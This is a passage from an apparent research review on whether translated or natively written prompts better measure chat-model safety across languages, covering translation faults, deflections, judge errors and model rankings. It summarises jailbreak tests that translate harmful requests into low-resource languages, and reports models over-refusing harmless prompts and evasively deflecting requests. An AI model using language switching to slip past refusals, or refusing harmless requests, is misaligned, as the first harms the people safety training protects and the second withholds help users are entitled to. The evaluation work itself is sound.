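The paper's introduction argues that translation can lose cultural nuances and so understate toxicity, but the team does not mention translation when it explains its results. It attributes the gap with RTP-LX to its longer prompts. For WildChat, it suggests that training has made models less vulnerable to what users type than to toxic text from the web. Both explanations are plausible, and they leave little support for the claim that later papers cite.

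The collection is also partly translated. The web archives had removed pages containing words on a list of obscenities, which left very little toxic text in nine of the 17 languages, including Arabic, French and Korean. Jain and colleagues filled the gap with machine translations of toxic passages. These make up 16.8% of the collection and nearly a third of the prompts in the nine languages. Since the team added them to supply toxic material, their share among the most toxic prompts must be even higher.

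They found a correlation of 0.73 between the toxicity scores of these passages before and after translation, and concluded that a small amount of translated data isn't necessarily a problem. That is fair, although a correlation would not reveal a drop in scores that affected all the passages equally.

Comparing English results on PolygloToxicityPrompts and RTP-LX could largely settle whether translation explains the gap between them. Neither dataset's English prompts are translated, so any gap in English must have another cause. If that gap were as large as the gap in other languages, translation would explain none of the difference.

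### Why a forum post is not a request

The larger problem is that web text contains few of the requests a safety test is meant to cover. Jain and colleagues ran Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, on their roughly 25,000 English prompts. It marked two-thirds as safe and almost all the rest as sexual content. Only 60 involved criminal planning, and one involved weapons. A model's score on these prompts therefore gives almost no evidence of whether the model would help someone commit a crime.

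A toxicity filter can assess an abusive forum post as it stands, because the harm is already in the text. A chat model has nothing to refuse, because the post is addressed to other people and, unlike a harmful request, doesn't ask the model to produce anything. If researchers build a question around the post, the final wording is partly theirs. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that web text may not represent the way people talk to language models.

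LinguaSafe, by Ning and colleagues, shows how much a test's construction can matter. Under its collection guide for discrimination, for instance, native speakers record biased statements along with their context and the group they target. In part of the test, the model must identify which of five items are unsafe. A model's vulnerability score averages its results on these questions with its rate of unsafe responses to direct prompts, so the score partly measures whether the model recognises harm rather than whether it causes any.

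LinguaSafe contains native, translated and adapted prompts, but neither the paper's main results nor its appendices separate the three. The differences it reports between languages therefore can't show whether native prompts are harder for models. With separate results, it could have been the best available source for comparing native and translated prompts.

If the team published such a split, two features of the dataset would complicate it. The automatic detectors that filtered the native data would tend to remove harms that only local people recognise. The team also told reviewers of adapted prompts to maintain or increase the toxicity of the original, so adapted prompts may be harsher than the English ones they came from. Ning and colleagues labelled the severity of each entry, so they could at least compare native, translated and adapted entries of equal severity.

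### Singapore's forum comments

To build a benchmark called RabakBench, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, began with forum comments in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore with elements of Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. They used templates to turn some comments into instructions to an assistant. They also had language models generate Singlish prompts to find cases that five existing safety filters misclassified, and a person removed the unnatural ones. GPT-4o mini then translated all 1,341 items into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, guided by examples that language professionals had checked.

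The team tested 13 safety filters and no chat models. They scored each filter from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct with the share of unsafe items it catches. The table shows five of the filters.

| Filter | Singlish (original) | Chinese (translated) | Malay (translated) | Tamil (translated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
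| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |

Chua and colleagues stress that WildGuard's average score fell from 86.1 on standard English benchmarks to 47.3 on theirs. Most of that fall came from the Malay and Tamil translations, which WildGuard handles badly, rather than from the natively written Singlish comments, on which it scored 78.9. Qwen3Guard, which handles all four languages well, did slightly better on every translation than on the Singlish originals. This could mean that Singlish slang is a little harder for it, or that translation replaced the slang with more standard language. Translating the comments into standard English would test this more directly, because it would change the style without moving to a distant language.

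The absolute scores need careful interpretation because about 77% of the items are unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87, higher than any score in the table. The team also kept some items because particular filters had misclassified them, and four of those five filters are among the 13 tested.

RabakBench exposes a kind of error that translated prompts would rarely reveal. Singlish speakers may express frustration by joking about jumping onto the train tracks, and most filters treat the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm. A filter that makes this mistake blocks harmless speech by local users. Evaluators could easily overlook such errors if they collect native text only to look for more dangerous answers.

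### How little has been written from scratch

Other sources of natively written prompts provide even less evidence about chat models than Aya Red-teaming does. The Southeast Asian and Thai benchmarks described earlier each contain some, but the first tested filters and the second mixed them with material from other sources. The Amplify Initiative, described by Anyanwu and colleagues, gathered 8,091 adversarial queries in seven languages, including Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin, from 155 experts in various fields. It aimed to collect data rather than evaluate models.

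None of these projects sampled real messages to chatbots. WildChat contains such messages, but they are mostly in English, and few of its users were trying to cause harm. For now, the cheapest way to improve the evidence is probably to run current models on the Aya prompts, in the original languages and in English, and have native speakers judge the answers. The expensive part, writing several thousand prompts, was finished in 2024.

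## Errors of translation, comprehension and scoring that look like safety differences

If someone ran current models on the Aya prompts, a gap between the natively written and translated sets could still come from measurement error. A translator may have changed a prompt's meaning, which mainly affects the translated set. A model may not understand a prompt, which affects the natively written set more and makes the model look safer there than it is. A judge may mislabel responses in a way that favours either set, and hardly anyone has checked which.

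### Mistranslated prompts

For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Koyejo and colleagues had one native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate MultiJail's 315 translated prompts in their language from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent). The raters gave 40 of the 945 translations a 1 or 2 and found notable problems in another 66, so 11% were faulty. Native speakers had produced these translations, so cheaper sets may well be worse.

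To find out whether the faults affected safety results, the team compared the ratings with the remaining gap mentioned earlier, which is specific to one prompt in one language. They calculated it with item response theory, which exam designers use to find questions that are unfairly hard for one group of students. Here the models are the students, and a safe response is a correct answer:

log-odds of a safe response = α × (model's robustness in that language − prompt's difficulty in English − language's general difficulty − gap)

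The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a safe response divided by the chance of an unsafe one. α measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and averages 2.72. The gap is what the other terms don't explain. A gap of zero means that models respond safely to the prompt in Bengali as often as its difficulty in English and the general difficulty of Bengali would predict. A positive gap means that they respond safely less often than predicted. If the other terms predict a 90% chance of a safe response to a prompt with an average α, a gap of 0.5 lowers that chance to 70%, and a gap of 1 lowers it to 37%.

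The average gap was 0.58 for translations rated 1 or 2 and 0.13 for those rated 4 or 5. Yet across all 945 pairs, rating and gap had almost no correlation (−0.01). Both results are possible because a few very bad translations caused large gaps. Six of the 50 largest gaps belonged to translations rated 1 or 2, when chance would predict about two. In one Bengali example, a request about stealing a car had become a question about warming one up. The six gaps add up to 20.6, nearly nine-tenths of the total for the 40 poor translations. The gaps for the other 34 average about 0.08, no larger than the average for good translations.

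These six errors made models look less safe. Explaining how to warm up a car is harmless, so either the models guessed the original meaning or the judge marked harmless answers as unsafe. Mistranslation can also lower an unsafe rate if it leaves the prompt too garbled to answer.

Proofreading would not have removed all the large gaps, because 12 of the 30 flawless translations described earlier had a cultural mismatch or a shift in framing. Some referred to American institutions, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a plausible cause of some gaps. The evidence supports little more than that, because they report no similar review of prompts with small gaps, and many of those may also contain foreign concepts, since the set is mostly American in origin.

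Natively written prompts avoid these problems unless someone translates them for the judge or for a comparison with English. The "local" prompts in TukaBench and AfriGuard are themselves translations, so they are subject to the same problems.

### When a model does not understand the prompt

TukaBench's three labels show what an unsafe rate can conceal. Akinode and colleagues give these averages for 16 models on their translated, adapted and locally authored prompts combined:

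| Response | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Deflected | 6.1% | 20.1% |

The unsafe rate rose by only 1.4 points, but refusals fell by 15 points, and deflections made up most of that drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest unsafe rate of the 16 models in English (2.1%) and in the African languages (2.4%), but its deflection rate doubled from 21.9% to 44.0%.

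A deflection does no harm at the time, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it understood the request, and a later version may well understand it. Grok-3 deflected 50.1% of the locally authored prompts in Amharic, and Grok-4.3 deflected 27.4%. Refusals rose from 36.7% to 54.2%, and unsafe responses rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. In net terms, refusals replaced about three-quarters of the lost deflections, and unsafe responses replaced the rest. OpenAI did better between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, as deflections fell from 43.7% to 31.2% and unsafe responses fell from 17.8% to 11.9%.

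The same thing can happen within a single model. Akinode and colleagues also tested versions of the locally authored prompts that mix an African language with English, as many bilingual people do. Gemini 3.1 Pro's deflections fell by 51 points and its unsafe rate rose by 24 points, to 26.8%. GPT-4o's deflections fell by 8.6 points and its unsafe rate fell slightly. Mixing languages may affect safety in ways other than comprehension, but Gemini's very low unsafe rate on the unmixed prompts was clearly due in large part to requests it never properly answered.

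A model may deflect a prompt that it understands. The judge's instructions define the label as an "irrelevant, incomplete, or evasive response", and Gemini surely understood the English prompts that it deflected. Harmless prompts help to separate misunderstanding from evasion, since a model has little reason to evade them. Eight models deflected an average of 12.6% of TukaBench's harmless prompts in English and 27.9% in the African languages. The difference of 15 points is a reasonable estimate of how often the language itself caused a deflection.

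The problem can also be much smaller. When Zhang and colleagues audited xAI's Grok models on MultiJail, they found incomprehension in only 2.2% of responses in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Excluding those responses changed the unsafe rate by less than one percentage point in each language. However, they used a narrower definition, counting a response only if it showed that the model could not process the language.

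### Deflections hide more in the local prompts

Failed comprehension affects some prompt sets more than others. For the nine models with full published results, deflections in the African languages averaged 10.5% on translated prompts, 20.2% on adapted ones and 23.0% on locally authored ones. The English averages were 1.8%, 7.0% and 7.7%. The extra detail in the local prompts may make them harder to understand.

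The measured effect of local content therefore depends on how an evaluator treats deflections. The first row below repeats the earlier TukaBench calculation, and the other rows change only that treatment.

| Treatment of deflections | Content effect in English | Content effect in African languages | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 11.2 points (5.8% to 17.0%) | 5.2 points (15.3% to 20.5%) | −6.0 points |
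| Left out | 12.4 points (5.9% to 18.3%) | 8.6 points (17.1% to 25.7%) | −3.8 points |
| Counted as unsafe | 16.4 points (7.6% to 24.0%) | 14.9 points (25.8% to 40.7%) | −1.5 points |

None of these treatments is right in every case. Counting deflections as safe suits an evaluator measuring how much harm a model does now. Leaving them out gives a better idea of its safety training, if the prompts it understood resemble those it didn't. Under all three treatments, the African setting matters more in English. But the difference between English and the African languages, which looked substantial before, nearly disappears if every deflection counts as a failure.

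### Judges in languages they know less well

The judge can have the same weakness in a language. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers per language label five models' responses to the same 50 prompts, then compared the majority label with the labels from three judge models. GPT-4.1 was the judge for the benchmark's main results.

| Judge | Swahili | Hausa | Chichewa | Yoruba | Igbo | Amharic |
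|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8% | 69.5% | 66.1% | 60.6% | 57.8% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 75.3% | 75.7% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 64.7% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.0% | 73.6% | 67.6% | 69.0% | 67.1% | 60.1% |

The Amharic figure for GPT-4.1 is even worse than it looks, because a judge that labelled every response a deflection would have matched the human majority at least as often. The human majority labelled 63% of Amharic responses as deflections, and the comparison excludes cases where all three humans disagreed.

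Some of the disagreements are between "refused" and "deflected" and don't change the unsafe rate, but others probably do. GPT-5.2's unsafe rate was 25.7% under the human labels. Under GPT-4.1's labels it was 9.3% on all prompts and no higher than 13% on any of the three sets. The 50 prompts may have been harder than average, but a difference this large suggests that GPT-4.1 missed many unsafe responses.

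If so, TukaBench understates unsafe rates in African languages, and probably the content effect too. A judge that detects only half of the unsafe responses and raises no false alarms will halve the measured difference in unsafe rates between any two sets. A measured content effect of 5.2 points would then correspond to a true effect of 10.4, close to the 11.2 points measured in English. Judging errors alone could therefore explain most of the apparent interaction, even if deflections had no effect. The human check did not include English, so it is not known whether GPT-4.1 missed as large a share of unsafe responses there.

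Other teams report much better agreement. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), the judge and native speakers had a kappa of 0.81 to 0.84 on whether responses in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi were safe. Zhang and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.2, matched one human rater on 93% of responses and another on 97%. But the check covered only 30 responses per language, and for most languages the raters relied on Google Translate.

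A judge's reliability seems to depend on the type of judgment as well as the language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a model judge agreed very poorly with humans when comparing answers in Bengali and Marathi, the same two languages in which IndicSafeEval's judge did well. A plain refusal is easy to recognise in any language, so a judge can assess safety accurately without a detailed understanding of the Bengali text. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a result in which five judges had an average kappa of only about 0.3 across 25 languages.

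High agreement can also be misleading. If 95 of 100 responses are safe, a judge that labels every response safe will agree with humans 95% of the time and miss all five harmful ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found a similar problem when six judges scored the same items in English and five translations. In some categories, a judge gave nearly the same labels in every language mainly because one label was so common.

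### 144 unsafe answers or 4

The choice of scoring method can matter more than anything else in a test. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, machine-translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and sent them to three small open models. They translated the responses back into English and scored each of the 150 pairs of request and model in three ways:

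| Scoring method | Pairs scored as unsafe |
|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase in the response | 144 of 150 (96.0%) |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 94 of 150 (62.7%) |
| Qwen3-30B, following a rubric for specific and convincing harmful help | 4 of 150 (2.7%) |

The researchers then read the 50 responses from one model, Vicuna, that a separate scorer had selected for the classifier. In 31 of them, Vicuna had translated the request back into English instead of answering it. TukaBench would label these as deflections. The phrase check counts them as unsafe because they contain no refusal, while a test with only the labels safe and unsafe would normally count them as safe. The same failure of comprehension can therefore make a model look safe or unsafe, depending on the scoring method.

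Part of the gap comes from how each method handled the four translations of a request. The phrase check counted a pair as unsafe if any of the four responses lacked a refusal, while the classifier scored only one selected response. The true number is unknown because Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to compare with, but 4 is probably much closer to it than 144. Choosing the method with the lowest count isn't a general solution, however, because on another type of attack the classifier found no unsafe responses and Qwen3-30B found 56.

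### Do judges do worse on local prompts?

None of the benchmarks described so far appears to report its judge's errors separately for translated and local prompts. Akinode and colleagues break down agreement by language and model but not by prompt set. They have released the human labels, so anyone could make the comparison if the 50 prompts came from more than one set.

The closest evidence comes from the Southeast Asian test of safety filters, in which Tasawong and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether responses were harmful, as a judge does. In English, it scored 90.4 on responses to general prompts and 64.5 on responses to the template-based cultural prompts. In the Southeast Asian languages, the scores were 88.2 and 61.7. The drop of about 26 points between general and cultural prompts in both cases suggests that GPT-4o lacked local knowledge more than language skills. This evidence is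 weaker than it looks because many of the cultural items had disputed labels and GPT-4o had written the cultural responses.

IndicSafe's judge missed some responses that promoted caste stereotypes, and GPT-4 found only about half as much harm in answers to the Aya prompts as native speakers did. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree* found that judges scored cultural sensitivity less consistently across languages than any other quality.

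Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 30% on both translated and local prompts, and the judge catches 80% of unsafe responses to the translated prompts but only 60% of those to the local ones. If the judge never flags a safe response, the measured rates are 24% and 18%, and the model looks safer on the local prompts. A judge that is more likely to flag responses that mention an unfamiliar ethnic group would have the opposite effect. If it catches 80% of unsafe responses in both sets but wrongly flags 2% of safe responses to translated prompts and 10% of those to local ones, the measured rates are 25% and 31%.

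Errors of this size are plausible, and most reported gaps between translated and local prompts are not much larger. A better judge could considerably change, or even reverse, the 5-point content effect in TukaBench's African languages, the 7-point gap in the Korean image benchmark and the 10-point gap between Aya's global and local prompts.

### How to limit each error

Native speakers' ratings of the translations let evaluators calculate the most that bad translation could change the unsafe rate. If 40 of 945 prompts are badly translated, they can't shift the rate by more than 4.2 percentage points, even if every one of them gives the wrong result. Including the 66 with lesser problems raises the maximum to 11.2 points. Automatic quality scores are a poor substitute for these ratings. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average correlation between the two was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai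 and 0.09 in Chinese. To catch shifts in framing, evaluators could ask other native speakers, who have not seen the English, how threatening each request sounds.

The simplest check for comprehension errors is to report the unsafe rate twice, counting deflections first as safe and then as unsafe. If a better grasp of the language changed only the deflected responses, the new rate would fall between the two. Harmless prompts can show how much of the deflection comes from the language, but both the translated and the natively written prompts need matching harmless ones. TukaBench has these for its translated prompts but not for its local ones.

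Researchers can also compare an open model with a copy from which the tendency to refuse has been removed, as *Who Pays More for Safety?* does using translated MultiJail prompts. If the copy also gives few harmful answers in a language, the original's low unsafe rate probably reflects weak language skills and not safety training. Running the test on local prompts as well would show whether models understand the two sets equally well.

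For judging, a second model is a cheap first check. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised GPT-4o mini's unsafe rate from 6.6% to 9.7%. The national institutes behind *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* also recommend varying the wording and language of the judge's instructions. But two judges can miss the same local harm, so evaluators still need human labels for a random sample from each combination of language and prompt set. They can then correct the measured rate:

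true rate = (measured rate − share of safe responses wrongly flagged) / (share of unsafe responses caught − share of safe responses wrongly flagged)

If a judge catches 70% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, a measured unsafe rate of 20% implies a true rate of 23%. The human labels also have limits. Tasawong and colleagues' annotators disagreed more about cultural content than about general content, and in TukaBench the three annotators each gave a different label to 14% of the Amharic responses.

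Akinode and colleagues paid 20 cents per label, so three labels on each of 250 responses would cost $150 for one prompt set in one language. In this example, about 58 of those responses would be unsafe. The sample would place the share of unsafe responses the judge catches between roughly 58% and 82%, and the true unsafe rate between about 19% and 28%. That is precise enough to reveal a judge that misses half the unsafe responses to local prompts, but confirming a 5-point gap would require several times as many labels.

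## Whether the two kinds of prompt rank models alike

A developer choosing between two models for Swahili speakers may need to know only which one is safer. A test can rank them correctly even if deflections and judging errors shift the unsafe rates by ten points, as long as the errors are similar for both models.

"Ranking" can mean three different things here:

- the order of models, with each model's unsafe rate averaged over several languages
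- the order of models within one language
- the order of languages within one model, which shows where that model is least safe

Results from translated and local prompts mostly match on the first, match less on the second and hardly match at all on the third. The safety evidence comes from TukaBench and MSafeTemp, whose local prompts all started as English text.

### Models on average

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two tests agree on an order:

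ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relationship. Models with equal rates share the average of their ranks, and the calculations below include the usual correction for ties. All correlations for TukaBench and MSafeTemp are this reference's own calculations from the published unsafe rates.

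The table averages the results of Akinode and colleagues over the six African languages in which they tested all nine models. It leaves out English and isiXhosa, so some figures differ slightly from those given earlier. Rank 1 is the safest.

| Model | Translated | Locally authored | d² | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.2% (1) | 12.9% (2) | 1 | 11.8% (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.5% (2) | 12.0% (1) | 1 | 7.2% (1) |
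| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.3% (3) | 13.7% (3) | 0 | 11.3% (3) |
| Grok-4.3 | 9.0% (4) | 17.2% (4) | 0 | 8.7% (2) |
| GPT-4o | 15.7% (5) | 25.9% (7) | 4 | 28.8% (7) |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 18.0% (6) | 18.5% (5) | 1 | 19.0% (5) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.0% (7) | 22.2% (6) | 1 | 24.7% (6) |
| Grok-3 | 29.8% (8) | 28.8% (8) | 0 | 35.8% (8) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% (9) | 28.9% (9) | 0 | 37.0% (9) |

The rank correlation between the translated and locally authored prompts is ρ = 1 − (6 × 8)/(9 × 80) = 0.93, where 8 is the sum of the squared rank differences. (The printed averages, which include English, give 0.95.) The correlation between the translated and adapted prompts is 0.83. With only nine models, the usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.7 to 0.99 for the 0.93 and 0.4 to 0.96 for the 0.83, so the difference between the two correlations means little.

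The two kinds of prompt still rank models similarly under some changes of method. If deflections count as unsafe, the correlation between translated and locally authored prompts is 0.88. Akinode and colleagues also tested a larger set of models with an automated attack added to the prompts, which raised unsafe rates. For the 13 models with complete results in the six languages, the correlation is 0.82.

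MSafeTemp reports similar figures for its eight open models. The correlation between results on the generic translated prompts and results on those with local names is 0.92 for HarmBench requests and 0.95 for WildGuardMix requests.

### Which changes of place are real?

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 swap first and second place in the table, almost certainly because of noise. On the translated prompts they gave 19 and 21 unsafe responses out of 600. The selection filter may also have slightly disadvantaged GPT-5.2 on the locally authored prompts, since GPT-5.2 did the filtering.

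GPT-4o fell from fifth on translated prompts to seventh on locally authored ones. An evaluator using only the translated set would have called it about equal to DeepSeek-3.2, because its unsafe rate was 2.3 points lower, which is within sampling error. On locally authored prompts its rate was 7.4 points higher. The standard error of this 9.7-point shift is 2.5 points if all the responses are independent, and 6.2 points if the six language versions of a prompt add no more information than one. The right figure is somewhere in between, and pairing the two models' answers would probably reduce it, so the shift is probably real.

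The clearest reversal in MSafeTemp is between two sizes of the Swiss model Apertus. Apertus-70B had a higher unsafe rate than Apertus-8B on the translated HarmBench prompts, but only about half of Apertus-8B's rate on the prompts with local names. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because Apertus-70B did worse in 44 of 59 languages on the translated prompts, and Apertus-8B did worse in at least 51 of 58 on the local ones.

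The names themselves may not be responsible, however. *How I Aligned Your Model* breaks down the translated results by type of harm:

| Translated HarmBench prompts | Apertus-8B | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 8.8% | 24.9% |
| Misinformation | 25.1% | 11.6% |

A request for false claims about a political party can include a local name, but a request for malicious code usually has no place for one. If the local set contains fewer cybercrime requests, that alone could put the larger model ahead. A change in the mix of harms can therefore change which of two models ranks higher, as well as their rates.

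These reversals barely lower the overall correlation because most of the other models have very different unsafe rates. Among the four least safe models on the translated HarmBench prompts, the correlation is only 0.4. Evaluators rarely need a test to know that a model with an unsafe rate of 0.4% is safer than one with 13%. They are more likely to be choosing between models with similar rates, and the overall correlation of 0.92 is weak evidence that the two kinds of prompt would rank those models alike.

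### English tests give a poorer ranking

Model rankings on translated prompts match those on locally written prompts much better than rankings on the English originals do. In TukaBench, the ranking on the original English prompts correlates at only 0.43 with the ranking on locally written prompts in African languages. In MSafeTemp, the correlation between the English and translated versions of the HarmBench templates is 0.22. Olmo-3.1-32B tied for the lowest unsafe rate on the English templates but had the highest on the translated ones.

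English prompts with African content match the model ranking on locally authored African-language prompts better than the English originals do. The correlation with that ranking is 0.75 for TukaBench's adapted prompts in English and 0.93 for the translated prompts. Translation's advantage depends on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked fifth on the adapted English prompts and last in the African languages. Without it, both correlations are 0.90.

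### Models within one language

Averaging over six languages hides a lot of disagreement. The next table shows the correlation between model rankings on translated and natively written prompts within each language.

| Language | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.93 |
| isiXhosa (eight models) | 0.90 |
| Chichewa | 0.85 |
| Igbo | 0.82 |
| Hausa | 0.75 |
| Yoruba | 0.66 |
| Amharic | 0.45 |

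In Swahili, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 rank in the top two on both sets of prompts, and Grok-3 ranks last on both. DeepSeek-3.2 moves the most, from fifth to third.

DeepSeek-3.2 also accounts for most of the disagreement in Yoruba. It ranks eighth of nine on the translated prompts, with an unsafe rate of 30%, and third on the locally authored ones, with 15%. GPT-4o's unsafe rate rose from 20% to 32%. The gap between the two models therefore shifted by 27 points, with a standard error of about 7, which is much more than sampling error would explain. DeepSeek's unsafe rate was lower on the locally authored prompts because its answers missed the point more often. These deflections doubled from 17% to 34%, while its refusal rate barely changed, from 53% to 51%.

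The figure for Amharic is low because the models' unsafe rates on the locally authored prompts were too close together to give a reliable ranking for the translated prompts to match. All nine rates fell between 11.9% and 19.8%, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. The models also deflected 27% to 50% of these prompts, so even a precise ranking by unsafe rate would have been weak evidence of differences in their safety training.

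### Languages within one model

A developer may also want to know which languages most need extra safety training. On this question, the two sets of prompts give very different answers. These are the correlations between a model's order of African languages on translated prompts and its order on locally authored ones:

| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 |
| Grok-3 (six languages) | 0.60 |
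| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.45 |

With seven languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of these does. Amharic was GPT-4o's least safe language on the translated prompts, at 22%, but its safest on the locally authored prompts, at 18%.

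The two kinds of prompt still disagree when unsafe rates are averaged over the models. Swahili has the lowest average unsafe rate of the six languages on translated prompts and the highest on locally authored ones. Its high rank on the locally authored prompts isn't meaningful, though, because all the languages except Amharic are within 1.5 points of each other. A developer would prioritize Yoruba for more safety training based on the translated results, but would have no clear priority based on the locally authored ones.

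Much of the disagreement between the two rankings seems to come from deflections, in which a model gives an irrelevant answer instead of refusing. If deflections count as unsafe, Swahili is the safest language on both sets, and Yoruba is the least safe of the five written in the Latin alphabet. The correlation for those five languages rises from −0.5 to 0.9, though Amharic remains an exception, falling from second place to last. Models failed to refuse many more of the local prompts in every language, but in the languages where they are weakest, more of those failures were irrelevant answers.

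### A comparison from outside safety

MultiLoKo, the set of factual questions described earlier, shows the same pattern more clearly. When Hupkes and Bogoychev switched from local to translated questions, the ranking of their 11 models by average score did not change.

The order of languages by difficulty changed between translated and natively written questions. Within a single model, the correlation between the two orders ranged from 0.45 for Qwen2.5 72B to 0.88 for a version of Mixtral 8x22B. For the languages' average difficulty across all models, it was 0.78. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated questions may be good enough for comparing models on average, but not for deciding which languages to work on.

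They also compared human with machine translation. Machine translation lowered every model's average score, by 2% to 34% of its value, but barely changed the ranking. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, with three swaps between neighbours whose scores were not significantly different.

The two sets of questions ranked the models in exactly the same order, partly because the models differed so widely. Average scores ranged from 34.4% down to 2.5%, and eight of the 11 models were four base models and their chat versions. Some of the chat models scored badly because they refused harmless questions or ignored the required answer format, which would lower their scores on any set of questions. The top three models were within half a point of each other on both sets, so their matching order was partly luck.

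The result may not carry over to safety, mainly because a model that fails to understand a prompt can still score well on a safety test. A model with poor Bengali gets knowledge questions wrong whether they are local or translated. On a safety test, the same model may deflect and look safe, and local prompts tend to draw more deflections. Weak language skills can therefore raise a model's rank on the local prompts but not on the translated ones.

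MultiLoKo's English questions were also new, whereas many translated safety prompts come from public sets that some developers may have trained on. Translation may preserve some of the advantage this gives their models, which fresh local prompts would remove. Refusal also depends partly on company policy. A developer could choose to have its model refuse questions about one country's elections, but is very unlikely to deliberately remove the model's knowledge of that country's singers.

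### Why the order can hold while the rates move

In TukaBench, models' unsafe rates changed by between −3 and +10 points from translated to locally authored prompts. An equal change for every model would have left their ranking the same. The changes were uneven, but they were small compared with the differences between models, whose unsafe rates on translated prompts spanned 29 points.

The gaps between models were also narrower on the locally authored prompts, though the ranking changed little. The unsafe response rates of the four safest models were 6 to 10 points higher than on the translated prompts, while those of the two least safe were slightly lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe responses ten times as often as GPT-5.2 on the translated prompts, but only a little over twice as often on the locally authored ones. Someone who used the translated prompts to choose GPT-5.2 over Claude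 Haiku 4.5 would have picked the safer model but greatly overestimated the benefit.

Judging errors can leave the order alone for the same reason. GPT-4.1's labels and the human labels in TukaBench give very different unsafe rates, but the five models that people checked come out in the same order except that GPT-4o and Grok-3 swap the last two places. The correlation is 0.9. (The human labels cover only 50 prompts per language, so this is a rough comparison.)

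### What could upset the order

Tests cannot rank models whose unsafe rates are all close to zero. On TukaBench's original English prompts, six of the nine models gave zero to three unsafe responses out of 100, so their order was mostly luck. The same six had unsafe rates from 3% to 32% on the translated prompts. In MSafeTemp, Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsafe responses to the local HarmBench prompts in about 50 of 58 languages. As models improve, unsafe rates will be close to zero on more tests, and high rank correlations from older models will be a poor guide to newer ones.

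Tests that start from requests already known to draw unsafe answers, such as Marx and Dunaiski's live conversations, have the opposite limit. Their high unsafe rates make it hard to tell bad models from worse ones.

A single model that barely understands the language can also greatly reduce the agreement between rankings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not in the first table, deflected far fewer of the locally authored prompts when they were partly in English. Of the 12 models tested on both the African-language and mixed versions, it had the lowest unsafe rate on the African-language prompts and the highest on the mixed ones. The two rankings correlate at 0.52 with Gemini and 0.97 without it. Both versions had the same content, so this compares languages rather than translated and local prompts, but a similar model could reduce agreement in that comparison too.

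The two kinds of prompt are also likely to rank models trained for one region differently. All nine models in the TukaBench table come from American or Chinese companies, and an African developer's model might do much better on local prompts than its rank on translated ones suggests. In ROK-FORTRESS, a Korean setting lowered the risk score of the Korean model K-EXAONE more than that of any other model. The Typhoon models may have trained on some of the Thai prompts, which might make them look safer on those prompts than they are.

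Much of the agreement between the two rankings may reflect how readily each model refuses prompts in general, including harmless ones. Akinode and colleagues also tested eight of the models on harmless prompts. Models that refused more of these in the African languages tended to have lower unsafe rates, with a correlation of −0.98 on the translated harmful prompts and −0.86 on the locally authored ones. GPT-5.2, which ranks first or second on both sets of harmful prompts, answered only 24% of the harmless prompts, while Grok-4.3 answered 41%.

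Over-refusal can't be the whole explanation, because the corresponding correlation on MSafeTemp's translated HarmBench prompts is only −0.22. But it can still make different models look alike. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B tie for first place on those prompts with an unsafe rate of 0.4%, yet Qwen refused 3.5% of the matching harmless requests, while GPT-OSS refused 31.8%.

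## What evaluators use in practice and what each kind of prompt can decide

Most evaluators who test a model outside English rely at least partly on translated prompts. These are sensible for choosing between two models, because they usually rank models the same way natively written prompts do, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe enough to launch in a language such as Swahili. They also can't reveal harms missing from the English set.

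### What the benchmarks contain

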